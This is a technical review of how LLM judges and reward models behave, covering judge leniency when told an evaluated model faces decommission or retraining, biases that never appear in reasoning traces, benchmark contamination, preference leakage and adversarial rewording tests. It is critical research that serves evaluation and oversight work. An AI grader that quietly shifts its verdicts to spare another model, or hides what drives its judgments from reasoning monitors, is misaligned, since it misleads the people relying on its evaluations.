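A judge that labels fewer responses unsafe can become more accurate, because flagging a refusal or a correct answer is a mistake. For DeepSeek-R1 on HarmBench under "Deployment", accuracy rose by 1.3 points on correct responses, 0.7 on refusals and 0.5 on overtly harmful responses. If every subtly harmful response should count as unsafe, accuracy on those fell by 9.8 points, and average accuracy across the four types fell by about 1.8. That assumption is open to question, because no judge flagged more than 39% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses at baseline.

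### Is the leniency systematic?

The main statistical argument uses 72 cells from HarmBench and WildGuard, each a combination of judge, dataset, response type and framing. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 cells show leniency, including those where nothing changed, and calculate that chance would produce that many less than once in a thousand times. A recount from the full results in their appendix gives 46 cells with fewer unsafe labels, 10 with no change and 16 with more. Adding the first two groups, as they do, gives 56 cells rather than 58.

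| Judge | HarmBench: fewer / same / more | WildGuard: fewer / same / more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 6 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 11 / 0 / 1 | 5 / 0 / 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 / 0 / 2 | 10 / 1 / 1 |
| All three | 30 / 3 / 3 | 16 / 7 / 13 |

Nearly all the evidence for a general shift toward leniency comes from HarmBench. On WildGuard, only DeepSeek-V3 was clearly more lenient. DeepSeek-R1, which showed the 9.8-point fall under the "Deployment" framing, became stricter under that framing on all four types of WildGuard response.

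The calculation also treats the 72 cells as independent coin flips, but three framings share each baseline, so one unusually strict baseline run can produce three lenient cells. DeepSeek-V3 flagged one of 150 HarmBench refusals at baseline and none under the other prompts. That response accounts for three of the 46 lenient cells, and each of the three counts as much as the cell with the 9.8-point fall. Refusals in the two safety datasets had baselines between 0% and 2.1%, which left almost no room for a decrease.

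Averaging the three framings within each combination of judge, dataset and response type leaves 24 groups, of which 17 shift toward leniency, 5 shift toward strictness and 2 don't change. If the groups were independent, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. But they aren't fully independent either, because all three judges saw the same responses. Some tendency toward leniency on these datasets is likely, but the evidence is much weaker than the published calculation suggests.

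The appendix also reports McNemar's test for five cells. The test uses only the responses whose verdict changed, and it measures whether the changes went mostly one way. If nine responses move from unsafe to safe and none move back, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004. All five cells are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and some at stricter ones.

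That is better evidence than the count of cells, because it compares verdicts response by response. The choice of cells was selective, though. The appendix calls them the five largest shifts, but its tables contain larger ones in the opposite direction. On MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 flagged 11.3 points more refusals under "Decommission" and 8.8 points more under "Retraining". The tables contain 102 cells, so about five would probably pass the 0.05 threshold by chance.

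It is also unclear how complete the DeepSeek-R1 results are. The paper says that every judgment yielded a verdict, but this judge's MT-Bench results cover only 9 to 13 responses per cell and omit two response types.

### Silence in the reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these reasoning traces and found no sign that the judge had considered the consequences. They conclude that the bias does not appear in the reasoning, so people who monitor the reasoning would miss it.

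A count of exactly zero is surprising because the keywords include "consequence", "production" and "permanently". A judge reasoning about whether a response helps someone make drugs or injure people would likely use some of these words even if it ignored the system prompt. The count may be zero because the search didn't receive the full reasoning text. It can support the claim of silent influence only if the same search finds the keywords in ordinary uses, and the paper reports no such check.

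### How much verdicts change anyway

The experiment had no unchanged rerun of the baseline and no control with a neutral sentence of similar length. Both checks matter because judges often change their verdicts for no apparent reason. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Rerunning the same setup at temperature zero, which should minimise randomness, changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out.

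Other judges are more consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four judges repeat their verdicts ten times at temperature zero. The verdicts changed at rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, mostly on close calls. Yorke's rate is probably higher because the two models being compared were closely matched and each outcome combined two verdicts, one for each order of the answers. The output format also matters. When GPT-4.1 gave only a label without reasoning first, reruns changed 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes.

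Random changes can shift the unsafe rate in a small cell by a few points. If a rerun flips a share f of N verdicts, with either direction equally likely, the rate typically moves by about √(f/N). If 10% of 150 verdicts flip, that is 2.6 percentage points. Many of the 72 shifts are no larger than this. The 9.8-point fall is almost four times as large, so random flips are unlikely to explain it, even though DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6.

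Sensitivity to wording in general is a more plausible explanation for the 9.8-point shift. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge fixed responses to 400 HarmBench prompts under 12 versions of the instructions. For responses from DeepSeek V3, the harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording that kept the structure and the judge's assigned role the same (for example, "senior AI safety evaluator" versus "seasoned content safety specialist") still moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. These are gaps between the highest and lowest of several prompts, so they overstate what one change typically does. Even so, adding a whole passage could shift the rate by 9.8 points without the judge caring what happens to the evaluated model.

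Yorke's design shows how to separate a change of context from ordinary instability. It subtracts the average rerun rate of the two setups from the rate at which outcomes differ between them:

excess = D(A, B) − [D(A, A′) + D(B, B′)] / 2

Adding a sentence that described the task as coding assistance changed the outcome on 23.3% of prompts. Rerunning each of the two setups unchanged gave a different outcome on 21.2% and 17.7% of prompts, so the excess over the average rerun rate was only 3.8 points. The excess was concentrated in maths prompts, for which the description was false. On coding prompts it was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

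This is also the closest published test of context that applies equally to both responses in a comparison. The sentence changed the overall score by 0.47 points, again indistinguishable from zero. Nobody told the judge whether the prompts came from a benchmark or from users, so the result can't rule out an effect of that information. It does show that a judge can be told something true about the kind of prompt and grade almost exactly as before.

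### Labels that judges follow but rarely mention

Context has much larger effects when it favours one response. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) attached invented labels to pairs of responses and then swapped them. It used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when that answer was dated 2025 and the second 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were swapped, a shift of 30 points. Swapping "expert" and "unknown source" labels produced a shift of 18 points. None of the judges' short explanations mentioned the labels.

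The follow-up, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, covered six judges and six kinds of label. Most of its GPT-4o results match the earlier ones exactly, so it extends the first experiment more than it replicates it. Some of the new results are far larger:

| Labels swapped | Judge and dataset | Shift in choices | Explanations that mention the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
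| Educated, uneducated | Qwen3-235B, LitBench | 74 points | 13% |
| 2025, 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku, LitBench | 71 points | 0% |
| Human, language model | Gemma-3-27B, LitBench | 45 points | 1.5% |
| 2025, 1950 | Gemma-3-27B, ELI5 | 37 points | 46% |
| 2025, 1950 | Qwen3-235B, ELI5 | 32 points | 57% |
| Black, white | Qwen3-235B, ELI5 | −3 points | 46% |

Labels for the author's gender did not consistently affect any judge's choices. Whether a judge mentioned a label did not reliably show whether the label affected its choices. Qwen3-235B often mentioned ethnicity, but its choices did not change consistently. Claude 3 Haiku's choices on LitBench followed the dates, though it never mentioned them.

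The missing acknowledgments are weaker evidence of hidden reasoning than they may seem. The judges had to output their choice before giving a brief reason, so the explanation couldn't guide the choice and had little room for more than one or two points. Neither study examined longer reasoning. Following a label can also be reasonable. An answer to a factual question is more likely to be out of date if it is from 1950, although the date is weak evidence of a short story's quality.

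In the earlier scoring model, these labels act as a feature f(y) that one response has and the other lacks, whereas both responses share any signal that the prompt comes from a benchmark. The large shifts therefore show how easily a difference between responses can change a verdict, but we can't use them to estimate the effect of recognising a benchmark.

### Recognition and reaction have not met in one experiment

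Some judges can tell many tests from real use when asked, and some change their verdicts when the context changes. Both findings are reasonably well supported, but they come from separate experiments, and none of the judges in the experiments on stakes and labels is among the twelve in *EvalDetectBench*. No published experiment appears to test whether a judge grades differently because it has recognised a benchmark.

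In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, the models that best identified test transcripts were the least affected by changes in how a harmful request was framed. The correlation was −0.79, and −0.77 after controlling for model size. This result is about whether models comply with requests, so it may not apply to grading.

An experiment could use existing methods to test both whether judges spot tests and whether they react to context. The judge would grade the same preference pairs under four conditions: with a sentence stating that the conversation comes from a public benchmark, with one stating that it comes from a user's chat history, with a neutral sentence of the same length, and with no added sentence. Since the pairs have labels, the researchers could measure accuracy as well as changed verdicts. In a separate call, they would ask the judge whether each conversation looks like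 a test, so that the question couldn't influence the grading.

Announcing the source tests only whether a judge would use that information. Testing whether it detects the source unprompted would also require the paired test-like and user-like wordings proposed above for reward models, with no announcement. If accuracy changed with the announcement but not with the wording, the judge would be reacting to being told about a benchmark but not recognising one on its own.

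## Audits of overlap between training data and reward benchmarks

Overlap audits compare the text of a grader's training data with the text of a benchmark. They help test whether the grader's apparent recognition of benchmark inputs comes from memorised items, but they can't show whether it has a more general ability to tell benchmark inputs from real traffic.

### How n-gram matching works

To check for overlap, a program takes every n-gram (a run of n consecutive words, say eight) in each benchmark prompt and searches for it in the training prompts. Lambert reports that such searches found TruthfulQA prompts in the preference dataset UltraFeedback, MATH problems in the training set NuminaMath, and safety-test prompts in WildChat. WildChat is a log of real traffic, so such logs can contain benchmark items too.

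Searching for exact text matches produces both false positives and false negatives. An audit in *SRPO* (2026) flagged three of the 500 problems in MATH-500, but the matches were stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that". Exact search also misses paraphrases, and it can miss a multiple-choice question whose options have been reordered.

Some developers therefore use other tests. *RouteLLM* (2024) converted prompts to embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and discarded test items with a similarity above 0.95 to any training example. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removed a prompt only if it shared a name, title or source text as well as n-grams, so it removed just 27 of 12,999 prompts. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a language model read each training sample beside a benchmark question and judged whether the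 sample would give an unfair advantage, for example by leaking the answer.

Most audits compare only prompts, not responses or labels. A reward model trained on the same prompt with other responses may know more about the question, but it hasn't learned which of the benchmark's two responses is labelled as better. Even in question-answering tests, text that overlaps heavily with a question may not reveal its answer, as *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes. The 10.8-point gain in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* came from training on whole items. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* reports that reward models memorise some preference pairs, so training on the labelled pairs would probably raise benchmark scores far more than training on the prompts.

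### The Skywork case

The best-documented audit of a reward model's training data dates from 2024. Liu and colleagues had released the Skywork dataset of 81,973 preference pairs, and a 27-billion-parameter model trained on it led the RewardBench leaderboard. While Liu and colleagues were writing their report, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts from Magpie Ultra, one of the dataset's sources, might overlap with the benchmark.

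As far as anyone knows, nobody deliberately copied these prompts from RewardBench. In the Magpie method, a language model is given an empty chat template, writes a user's message and then answers it. Llama 3.1 405B wrote Magpie Ultra this way. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, the leaderboard's maintainer, natolambert, suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of the prompts and that the model had reproduced them, but their exact origin remains unclear. Some RewardBench prompts came from popular training sets such as Alpaca, so a match doesn't necessarily mean that anything leaked from a benchmark.

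The audit script compares each RewardBench prompt with the opening user message of each training pair, ignoring the responses and labels. It counts the shared runs of 7 to 13 words and treats any count above zero as a match, so one shared seven-word phrase is enough. A shared passage of L words (with L at least 13) contains 7(L − 9) such runs. The three example matches, with scores of 2,128, 350 and 294, are therefore consistent with shared passages of 313, 59 and 51 words, which are almost certainly copies.

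Liu and colleagues ran the script on two other popular datasets and on both versions of their own:

| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 460 | 445 |

The original Skywork data has eight matching training prompts for every matched benchmark prompt, and Preference 700K has 19. Either the datasets repeat the same prompts many times or many of the matches are common phrases. The number of matched benchmark prompts for Skywork may also be too high, because the posted script searches Skywork's six sources separately and adds up the results, so it counts a benchmark prompt twice if it matches two sources.

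The cleaned version still overlaps with the benchmark. Liu and colleagues removed matching pairs only from Magpie Ultra, which cut matching training prompts by 92% but matched benchmark prompts by only 32%.

One contaminated dataset can affect much of a leaderboard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data.

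### What happened after cleaning

Liu and colleagues retrained both of their reward models on the cleaned data with the same settings. The average score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion-parameter one, whereas the scores should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. The table below lists the changes beside natolambert's match counts, grouped by section.

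| RewardBench section | Prompts matched in the original data | Change after cleaning, 8B | Change after cleaning, 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 37 of 358 (10%) | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| Chat Hard | 41 of 456 (9%) | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| Safety | 65 of 740 (9%) | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Reasoning | 530 of 1,431 (37%) | +0.5 | +2.0 |

Liu and colleagues write that scores rose in every category except Chat. That is true of the smaller model, but the larger one improved on Chat and lost 1.5 points, or about seven pairs, on Chat Hard. The Reasoning results are more informative because that category had by far the most overlap. Cleaning should therefore have lowered its scores the most, but both models did better on it afterward.

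Liu and colleagues suggest that removing contaminated data helped because many of the removed pairs expressed preferences at odds with RewardBench's. This is plausible, because Llama wrote both responses in each Magpie Ultra pair and another reward model, ArmoRM, chose the better one. A pair could therefore share a prompt with the benchmark but train the model toward a different preference. The improvement could also be due to chance, since the published comparison has only one cleaned model of each size.

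The comparison is also a weak test because at most 213 benchmark prompts, about 7% of the total, lost all their matches. Even if training on a prompt had raised accuracy on it by 10 points, losing those matches would have lowered overall accuracy by only about 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues also ran a stricter test, removing every pair with a matched prompt, whatever its source. They describe the results as virtually identical but give no figures.

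### A check on fresh prompts

RewardBench 2 provides another check for inflated scores, because most of its prompts are new. If familiar prompts raised a model's RewardBench score, that model's score should drop more on RewardBench 2 than its cleaned counterpart's. Malik and colleagues tested three of the four Skywork models, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports the score for the fourth, the cleaned 8B model.

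| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27B, original data | 93.8 | 75.8 | 18.0 |
| 27B, cleaned data | 94.3 | 75.3 | 19.0 |
| 8B, original data | 92.5 | 73.1 | 19.4 |
| 8B, cleaned data | 93.1 | 71.8 | 21.3 |

At both sizes, the score of the model trained on the contaminated data fell slightly less than that of the model trained on the cleaned data. On the new maths prompts, where the loss of familiar prompts should lower scores most, the contaminated 27B model scored 70.5 and the cleaned one 67.2. These differences are too small to show that contamination helped, since the sampling error of a RewardBench 2 average is about one point. But if the Magpie Ultra prompts had inflated the original scores by three or four points, the contaminated models' scores should have fallen noticeably further than the cleaned models' scores, and they didn't.

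The result doesn't extend to labelled pairs, because the audit never compared responses or labels. The audit also can't detect what the base models had already learned. If Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on these prompts, it may also have trained Llama 3.1 8B, the starting point for both 8B reward models, on them.

Developers can also fit a benchmark without any shared text, by keeping whichever training data raises the score, and an n-gram audit would not detect this. After further filtering, Liu and colleagues reached 96.8 with the 27B model and 95.5 with the 8B one. They did not release these versions, partly because they couldn't tell whether the gains came from overfitting. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two RewardBench versions agreed less closely for outside models than for models they had trained themselves, and took this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their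 models to the first version.

### Overlap in later reward models

In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared RewardBench with the training data of several reward models. They report substantial overlap for JudgeLRM and RM-R1 and very little for their own model, OpenReward, which uses search tools to check facts. They suggest this difference is why OpenReward's lead on RewardBench was relatively small.

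The scores reported for OpenReward only partly support the idea that overlap raised other models' RewardBench scores. OpenReward led JudgeLRM by 7.1 points on PandaLM, another test of pairwise judgments, but by only 3.2 on RewardBench. The lead would shrink this way if overlap had helped JudgeLRM. But OpenReward's lead over RM-R1 was larger on RewardBench, at 9.3 points compared with 6.7 on PandaLM. The three models also differ in training method and access to tools, so these gaps can't isolate the effect of overlap.

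An audit isn't possible when developers keep their training data private, as the Skywork team did with its second series. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, looked for indirect evidence of overlap in 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons. Each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. The responses still contained the answer, so accuracy should have stayed about the same.

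| Reward model | Original accuracy | After deletion | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| Skywork V1, Llama 3.1 8B, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| Skywork V1, Llama 3.1 8B, cleaned data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

Removing the repeated letters normally seems to lower scores by around five points, perhaps because the letters make the answer easier to find. The flagship model's score fell by more than twice as much. It had trained on about 14 million more pairs than the standard Llama version, and its advantage over that version disappeared without the letters. Wang calls this possible but not definitive evidence of contamination. The extra loss amounts to about a dozen verdicts, all from one subset of one benchmark.

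### Memorised items or a recognised template?

Wang's result could come from memorization of particular items. If the extra training data contained JudgeBench pairs, the repeated letters would be part of the memorized text, and deleting them would make the pairs less familiar to the model. The model might instead have learned something about the template that also works on questions it has never seen. Both responses in a pair end in five repeated letters, so a general preference for that format wouldn't favour either one. But the model could have learned to give the letters more weight when the prompt includes an instruction to write them.

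Testing the models on new questions in the same template would help show whether the flagship model's advantage came from memorised items or from recognising the template. With memorised items, the advantage should disappear on the new questions, even with the five-letter instruction in place. If the model recognised the template, the advantage should remain, and deleting the instruction should again lower its score more than the other models' scores. Nobody appears to have run this test.

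No one appears to have published an audit in 2026 of RewardBench 2, JudgeBench or RM-Bench comparable to the Skywork audit. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* lists 30 benchmarks in its contamination check, none of them a reward benchmark. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty evaluations of chat models but don't report a check against the preference datasets that reward models train on. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) avoids the problem by using only benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model, which rules out RewardBench for any recent model. That protection is temporary for benchmarks with public data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that even a benchmark built by rewriting old items can enter later training data.

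### Preference leakage

Developers often train a model on responses written by a stronger one, then use the stronger model, or a related model, as the judge. This is a form of contamination that involves no benchmark items. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on the judges' own output.

They took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. They then trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, using Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B as students. Each teacher finally judged the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. For teachers i and j, the preference leakage score is

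PLS = ½ × { [WR(i,i) − AVG(i,j)] / AVG(i,j) + [WR(j,j) − AVG(j,i)] / AVG(j,i) }

Here WR(i,j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i, and AVG(i,j) is the mean of WR(i,i) and WR(i,j). If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the averages are 50%, so each fraction is 10/50 and the score is 20%. The scores below are averages over the two benchmarks.

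| Teachers, also used as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini, so a large score requires more than a judge rating its own student (a model trained on its output). The two judges must also differ in what they favour. The score compares the judges only with each other, and a judge might prefer its student's answers because the student learned to write what that judge considers good. Human labels provide a better test. On pairs that people had rated, GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its output more often than it wrongly favoured their competitors, with a gap of 17.8 points between the two error rates. A correction based on a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, whereas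 prompting left it at 18.3.

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, and to 2.8% when it was a more distant member of the family. The training method also mattered, with a score of 5.2% when the teachers only chose between responses and the students were trained on those choices with DPO.

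When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges did no better than chance, but BERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, matched answers to the right one of three students 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore carried clear traces of the teacher. Style seems to be one of them, because rewriting the answers to remove it lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. A judge can evidently react to features of a text without being able to identify its source. The same might be true of features that mark a benchmark prompt, though these are shared by both responses to that prompt.

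Malik and colleagues found a similar effect in reward models. Several reward models scored answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and showed a slight but statistically significant bias toward answers from their own base model or its relatives. If most of the better responses in a reward benchmark come from one model family, reward models built on that family could gain an advantage even if their training data contains no benchmark prompts. Malik and colleagues drew the responses in RewardBench 2 from 20 models partly for this reason.

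## Scores on rewritten and newly collected benchmarks

Overlap audits can find shared text but can't measure how much a grader's score depends on it. Changing the test gives more direct evidence. Some researchers edit a benchmark's existing pairs in ways that shouldn't change which response is better, and others collect new prompts and responses. If a grader has memorised items or relies on artifacts, its accuracy should fall on the new version. But most new versions are also harder, which lowers accuracy too.

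### A benchmark near its ceiling

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that RewardBench is no longer relevant for the best reward models, which exceed 95% accuracy and have little room left to improve. They also point to two artifacts, the boxed answer in the maths pairs and the use of GPT-4 to decide which response was better in some Chat Hard pairs. The second favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

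High scores on RewardBench are also a poor guide to scores on other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues' second Skywork paper compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench did not consistently score higher elsewhere than those scoring about 80. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on cleaned data beats GPT-4o on RewardBench by 94.3 to 86.7, but loses to it on RM-Bench by 67.6 to 73.1. RM-Bench adds small errors to good responses and varies their style, so the Skywork model could be fitted too closely to RewardBench, or style could mislead it more easily than it misleads GPT-4o.

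Researchers still use the old benchmark. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes it as close to saturation but keeps it because it is popular. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) reports results on both it and RM-Bench.

### Edits that should not change the winner

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 transformations to RewardBench pairs. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or putting the prompt into a cipher. Others imitate natural variation, such as typos and paraphrases, and the rest target code, maths or safety. The team tested seven reward models and three generative judges from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. The table shows accuracy before and after eight of the transformations for two reward models and one judge.

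| Edit | Skywork 8B, cleaned data | InternLM2-20B | Skywork-Critic-70B (judge) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation marks around everything | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Keyboard typos in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Chosen response placed before the prompt, with a note to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% | 95% → 81% |
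| Prompt in a cipher (each letter shifted by 13) | 91% → 66% | 92% → 68% | 95% → 86% |
| "Bad" written after each line of correct code, "good" after each line of buggy code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
| Each code answer followed by the other one, which never runs | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% | 99% → 49% |
| Answer formats swapped in maths | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |

The largest drops come from edits that no ordinary user would make. The Skywork model still scores 93% when "bad" follows the lines of both code answers, so its drop to 22% comes from labels that favour the wrong answer. This resembles the behaviour of the judges that followed invented labels and has little to do with recognising a benchmark.

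Wu and colleagues also trained a standard reward model of their own on HelpSteer2. Averaged over all the edits, it lost between 9 and 21 points per section:

| Section | Original pairs | Edited pairs | Drop, all edits | Drop, paraphrase only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 4.9 |

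Paraphrasing alone lowers scores by less than half of the average drop on Chat and Chat Hard, but by at least half on Safety. The paraphrase figure for Reasoning is hard to interpret because that section contains only maths and code, which the team did not paraphrase, according to the appendix.

Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases, and the team checked only a small sample by hand. Some paraphrases may have changed which response is better, for instance by softening a harmful one, making the original label wrong. But another model, trained with paraphrases as extra data, lost only 2.4 points on Safety, so wrong labels probably explain little of the 11.8-point loss.

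### What paraphrases and typos suggest

Paraphrasing lowered some leaderboard models' scores more than the standard model's. Across the three sections other than Reasoning, weighted by number of pairs, the standard model's score falls from about 83% to 74%. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's score falls from 91% to 75%, so its lead shrinks from about eight points to one. A model that had fitted the benchmark's particular wording would lose its lead in this way. Llama was instructed to keep the original style when paraphrasing, so a paraphrased test item should still look like a test item. Memorised items or artifacts of wording are therefore a likelier explanation than models recognising benchmark inputs.

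The typo result limits how much exact recall can matter. If 30% of words contain a typo, a run of eight words stays intact only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸), yet the Skywork model lost just four points. Typos also make a prompt look more like one typed in a hurry, so the small drop is evidence against a large effect of recognition. That evidence is mild because the responses had typos too and the prompts otherwise kept their formal wording. A test of recognition would need to rewrite the prompt alone as a casual request, and none of the 28 edits does this.

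The reward model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits. But two of the ten models have doubtful baselines. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored only 79% on the unedited pairs, against a published average of 94.3, and different averaging can't produce a gap that large. QRM-Llama3.1-8B rose from 71% to 83% when the team added meaningless phrases such as "and true is true". Something probably went wrong when the team ran these two models, so their drops should count for less.

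### The boxed answer

In RewardBench's maths pairs, the chosen response puts its answer in a box, using a LaTeX command common in mathematical writing, while the rejected response puts its answer under a heading that reads "Answer". A reward model could therefore do well on these pairs without checking any mathematics. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the rest of each solution unchanged. Accuracy fell for nine of the ten models. The smaller Skywork model had the largest drop, from above 95% to 73%. Scores fell for the chosen responses and rose for the rejected ones, as one would expect if the format itself affects the score.

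The 22-point fall overstates how much the artifact had raised the score, because swapping the formats takes the advantage from the correct solution and gives it to the wrong one. In the earlier worked example, removing the format difference would lower the margin only half as much as swapping the formats. The Skywork model's accuracy on maths pairs with matching formats should lie between 73% and 95%. It still preferred the correct solution in 73% of pairs when that solution was in the less favoured format, so it must also have used the content.

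InternLM2-20B stayed at 94% to 95%, so a reward model can do well on these pairs without relying on the box. For the models whose scores fell, the result is strong evidence that an artifact is part of the explanation. Every prompt in the experiment was a competition problem, so the result doesn't show whether these models reward boxes everywhere or only when the prompt looks like a test problem. Combining the swap with casual rewording, as proposed earlier, would show which.

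### Training a reward model to ignore wording

Wu and colleagues then tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording. For each response y in the training data, with human rating s, they added a paraphrase y′ and minimised

[r(x, y) − s]² + α[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]²

averaged over the data, with α = 10. Suppose a response has a rating of 3.0, and the model gives it 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.8. The error in the rating adds 0.04 to the loss, and the difference between the two scores adds 10 × 0.16 = 1.6. Training therefore pushes much harder for consistency than for matching the rating exactly.

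| Section | Change on original pairs | Change on edited pairs | New drop, all edits | New drop, paraphrase only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | −3.1 | +4.3 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | −4.2 | +3.6 | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Safety | −5.7 | −2.2 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | −1.7 | +3.2 | 15.8 | 5.5 |

Accuracy dropped less from original to edited pairs with this regularised model than with the standard one in every section, and about half as much in Chat and Chat Hard, but partly because the regularised model scored lower on the original pairs. In Chat Hard, the drop shrank by 7.9 points, of which 4.2 came from doing worse on the original pairs. In Safety, the regularised model did worse on both versions, so it was more consistent but less accurate. The gains on edited pairs in the other three sections are more meaningful, because the team trained the model only on paraphrases and most of the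 edits are of other kinds.

When the regularised model chose the best of 64 responses to a prompt, or selected data for further training, the results won up to 59% of comparisons with those of the standard model. This suggests that some of the accuracy it lost on RewardBench had come from sensitivity to wording that doesn't help elsewhere. The same Llama model that wrote the paraphrases judged these comparisons, and no human checked its verdicts.

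A reward model can become more consistent without losing benchmark accuracy. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) report gains on both RewardBench and reWordBench. They train reward models on pairs of responses in which a language model has improved or damaged one quality of a response, such as its factual accuracy. They also attach existing pairs of responses to unrelated questions and label them as ties, which discourages a reward model from favouring a response for its style when neither answers the question.

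### New prompts and four responses

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected mostly new prompts from WildChat users. The benchmark has 1,865 items in six sections. They used classifiers to select good prompts by topic and checked many items by hand.

| Section | Items | Source of the prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 475 | Users | They contain factual errors, some of which a model made on request |
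| Precise instruction following | 160 | Users, with an added rule | They break the rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Maths | 183 | Users | They give a wrong answer |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, an existing test | They comply when they should refuse at least in part |
| Focus | 495 | Users | They answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | The research team | They are wrong, while several other answers are right |

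Outside the Ties section, a grader must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. Scores are about 20 points lower than on RewardBench, but because guessing also scores lower, the drop doesn't by itself show how much the old benchmark inflated scores.

Much of the drop comes from having more responses to choose from. The larger Skywork model trained on cleaned data fell 19 points, from 94.3 to 75.3. If its errors are independent, its chance of scoring the correct response above all three wrong ones is 0.943³, or about 84%. The switch from two responses to four would therefore explain about 10 of the 19 points even if the new items were no harder than the old ones.

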